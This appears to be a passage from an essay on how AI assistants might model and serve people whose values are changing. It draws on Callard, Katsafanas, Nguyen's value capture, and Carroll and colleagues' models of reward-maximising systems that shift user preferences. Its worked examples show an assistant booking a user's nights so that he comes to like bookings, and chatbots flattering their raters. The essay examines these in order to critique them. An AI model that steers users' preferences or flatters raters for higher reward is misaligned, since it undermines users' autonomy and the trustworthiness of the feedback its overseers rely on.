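Leo wants a value he doesn't yet have. Agnes Callard calls working to acquire a new value *aspiration*. In the cases that interest her, the person only partly understands the value at first. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, discusses her example of two students in a music class, whom he names Brad and Jane. Brad only wants a good grade. Jane wants one too, but she would refuse any way of getting it that didn't also help her appreciate music. She doesn't appreciate it much yet, so she has to promise herself chocolate to sit through a symphony.

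Callard says that Jane acts on a *proleptic reason*. Part of it is what already appeals to her, such as the grade, and part reflects the person she is trying to become. Leo could be acting on a similar reason when he leaves a bar early to catch the last bus. He likes the relief on his friends' faces when he turns up, and he vaguely thinks that being reliable would be a better way to live.

A system that learned only from Leo's behaviour would probably miss this, since he is still late and needs small rewards to be on time. Writing "wants to be punctual" in his file isn't much better if the assistant treats punctuality as a result to deliver. It could order taxis, send apologies and move his appointments until he was never late, but this would be like giving Jane the grade without the music. An assistant would probably serve Leo better by reminding him what he had promised, leaving the decision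 to him, and giving fewer reminders as he improved.

Leo also can't become reliable by changing a setting. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, contrasts her account with the idea that a person makes one decision to change and the rest follows. According to a passage quoted in DemystifySci's *become your future self*, she thinks aspirants know their own grasp of the value is inadequate, so they need teachers, coaches and other helpers. An assistant therefore has more to do than follow Leo's present taste.

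Katsafanas doubts that aspiration requires a special kind of reason. He once hated running but liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge. As he got fitter, running became easier, and he noticed other things to enjoy, such as keeping going when he was tired. He came to love running itself. He thinks ordinary reasons that changed over time explain this. He adds that people often understand their goals poorly, even in something as common as an argument with a friend.

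An assistant can help Leo without settling this dispute, but Katsafanas's version is easier to model. The assistant could keep a changing list of what Leo likes about being reliable, instead of having to represent a value he can't yet describe. Katsafanas also observes that all of Callard's aspirants have people to imitate. Leo's assistant could learn more from knowing that he admires the friend who always turns up than from the word "reliable".

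*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, another response to the book, objects that Callard's aspirants respect their pursuits without wanting to engage in them. If Leo felt only a dull respect for reliable people, he might be taking on another imposed duty, as Ruth may have done. An assistant should therefore be prepared for him to try being reliable for a year and then decide he wants only part of it.

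### When the assistant can change the person it serves

Leo's assistant can also change what he wants. Carroll and colleagues study this with a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. It has the situations and actions of an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, plus a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can change both the situation and θ. Leo might therefore score the same trip differently after his θ changes.

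The main example involves Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He rates the first one a system shows him at −100, but seeing it changes him, and he rates each later one at +100. After the third, his ratings add up to +100.

A similar example shows how a system could earn more by making Leo predictable. Suppose his assistant plans ten trips, and for each one it either leaves his nights open or books them all. After a booked trip he is used to bookings, and after an open trip he has his old taste back. He rates trips as follows:

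| | Nights left open | Nights booked |
|---|---|---|
| Leo as he is now | 5 | −5 |
| Leo once he is used to bookings | 0 | 8 |

The 8 is higher than the 5 because Leo is easier to please when he is predictable. The assistant can find exactly the room he likes, whereas even a good open trip includes a cold night or two.

If the assistant adds up how Leo feels about each trip at the time, its objective is

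U(ξ) = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ₉(s₉, a₉, s₁₀),

where θ₀ is his state of mind at the start of the first trip, θ₁ at the start of the second, and so on. Leaving every night open earns 10 × 5 = 50. Booking every night earns −5 + 9 × 8 = 67, so the assistant books. Leo hates the first trip and enjoys the other nine. With four trips the bookings would earn 19 and the open nights 20, so it would have left him alone. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions in which the change can't be undone. If the changed person's average reward is higher, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

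They compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Leo's ten trips | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Leo at the time of each trip | Booked | Rewards changing him |
| Final reward | Leo after the last trip | Booked | Ignores what he wanted before |
| Initial reward | Leo before the first trip | Open | Can lock in his old taste |
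| Natural shifts reward | Leo as he would have developed without the assistant | Open | Gives up on helping him develop further, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leo at the time, provided the assistant doesn't alter how he develops | Open | May leave the assistant little to do |
| Myopic reward | Leo at the time, with no planning beyond the current trip | Open | Misses slow harm and limits what the assistant can do |
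| Privileged reward | One version of Leo that someone has picked as correct | Depends on the version | Someone has to pick |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Leo, each of whom must find the help at least as good as none | Open | May rule out all help |

The final reward objective produces the most aggressive booking. Once Leo is used to bookings, he rates all ten trips an 8 in retrospect, including the one he hated. Even a single trip would justify the change, since 8 is more than 5. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate replies after reading them. A model trained this way can get higher ratings by persuading or flattering its raters.

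Initial reward seems safest in this table only because the assistant learned Leo's taste while he liked open nights. If it had learned his taste during a year when he was ill and wanted everything booked, it would keep booking after he recovered, and would try to restore his taste for bookings whenever he lost it. Retraining might not help, because if Leo had grown used to bookings, he would ask for more.

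The objective can even push someone away from the values it started with. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would dislike being one. A system that served his original ambition would urge him into poetry and keep him there while he was miserable.

An assistant that looks only one step ahead isn't guaranteed to be safe either. A booked room on a wet night may please Leo even if he is spontaneous, so the assistant would offer one every wet night without considering the habit he was forming.

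Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD, short for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable, to permit only influence that every version of the person would welcome. It does not allow the assistant to book anything for Leo, because each booking gives the present Leo 10 points less than leaving the nights open.

The numbers also don't show whether a change is bad for Leo. Suppose the bookings were reminders of his promises instead. He finds the reminders irritating now and values them at −5, but he would value them at 8 if he became reliable. The table would be the same, but the change would look like the help he wanted. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their own examples, and they list as a limitation that their reward functions can't directly judge a change from one reward function to another. Leo's wish to become reliable is such a judgement, so a model of him would need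 to include it.

Their examples are small and assume that the system knows all the reward functions. Their real cases, flattery by language models and clickbait in recommender systems, fit the theory but don't show how an assistant would affect someone's way of living over ten years. They remain cautiously optimistic because, even without a theory of which self to serve, people manage to help friends who are changing.

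### When a label takes over

Ruth's assistant could also change her by giving her a simple description of herself. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how someone with rich or still-forming values can adopt a simplified version of them from their surroundings, which then dominates their decisions. One of Nguyen's relatives went on holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily step goals. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

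People can adopt such a measure knowingly, as many Fitbit owners do, and Nguyen doesn't think this is always wrong. The drawback is that they stop adjusting their values to their own lives. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to advance on the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He began looking for elegant climbs instead, and came home happy. If he had defined success by the scale, he would have ignored his unhappiness, which was the evidence that the scale didn't suit him.

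Suppose Ruth's assistant tells her every Sunday how many promises she has kept in a row. After a year, she might visit her father for ten minutes even though she has a fever, to avoid breaking the streak. If asked, she would still say that she wants him to be able to count on her. Nguyen calls this *application capture*, because she still holds her original value but the measure now determines how she applies it.

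A label without a number could have a similar effect. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen lists being "near a technology" as one setting where capture happens. A profile that contains "user is dutiful" simplifies a value, though it would capture Ruth only if she used it in place of her own judgment. The studies Nguyen relies on concern rankings and other measures, so applying his account to AI profiles extrapolates from them. He also doesn't count it as capture when people get values from their families and then adapt them. Ruth may therefore have made her mother's lesson her own by learning which promises not to make, and her assistant may then present a cruder version of it to her.

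A profile can also seem to confirm itself while Ruth stays the same. Suppose that when she has both a family duty and a chance to rest, she chooses the duty half the time. Because her profile calls her dutiful, the assistant mentions the chance to rest on only one occasion in five, and she does the duty whenever she hears of nothing else. She then does it on

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9,

or 90% of occasions. The assistant would take this as strong support for the label. If it counted only the occasions when it had mentioned both, it would still find that she chose the duty half the time. After a few years of hearing mostly about duties, though, she might really choose them more often, and even that count would no longer show what she had been like before.

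Dating each entry would help the assistant notice when one is old. The assistant could also record what a person does separately from what they are trying to become. Leo's file could then contain both "usually late" and "wants to be someone friends can rely on", and the assistant wouldn't have to treat either as a mistake.

Nguyen thinks people can use a simple measure safely if they regularly check it against what they care about and are willing to change or drop it. Ruth could do this with her profile once a year, preferably before reading the assistant's evidence for it. She might cross out "dutiful" and write that she keeps her promises to her father but would like to make fewer to everyone else.
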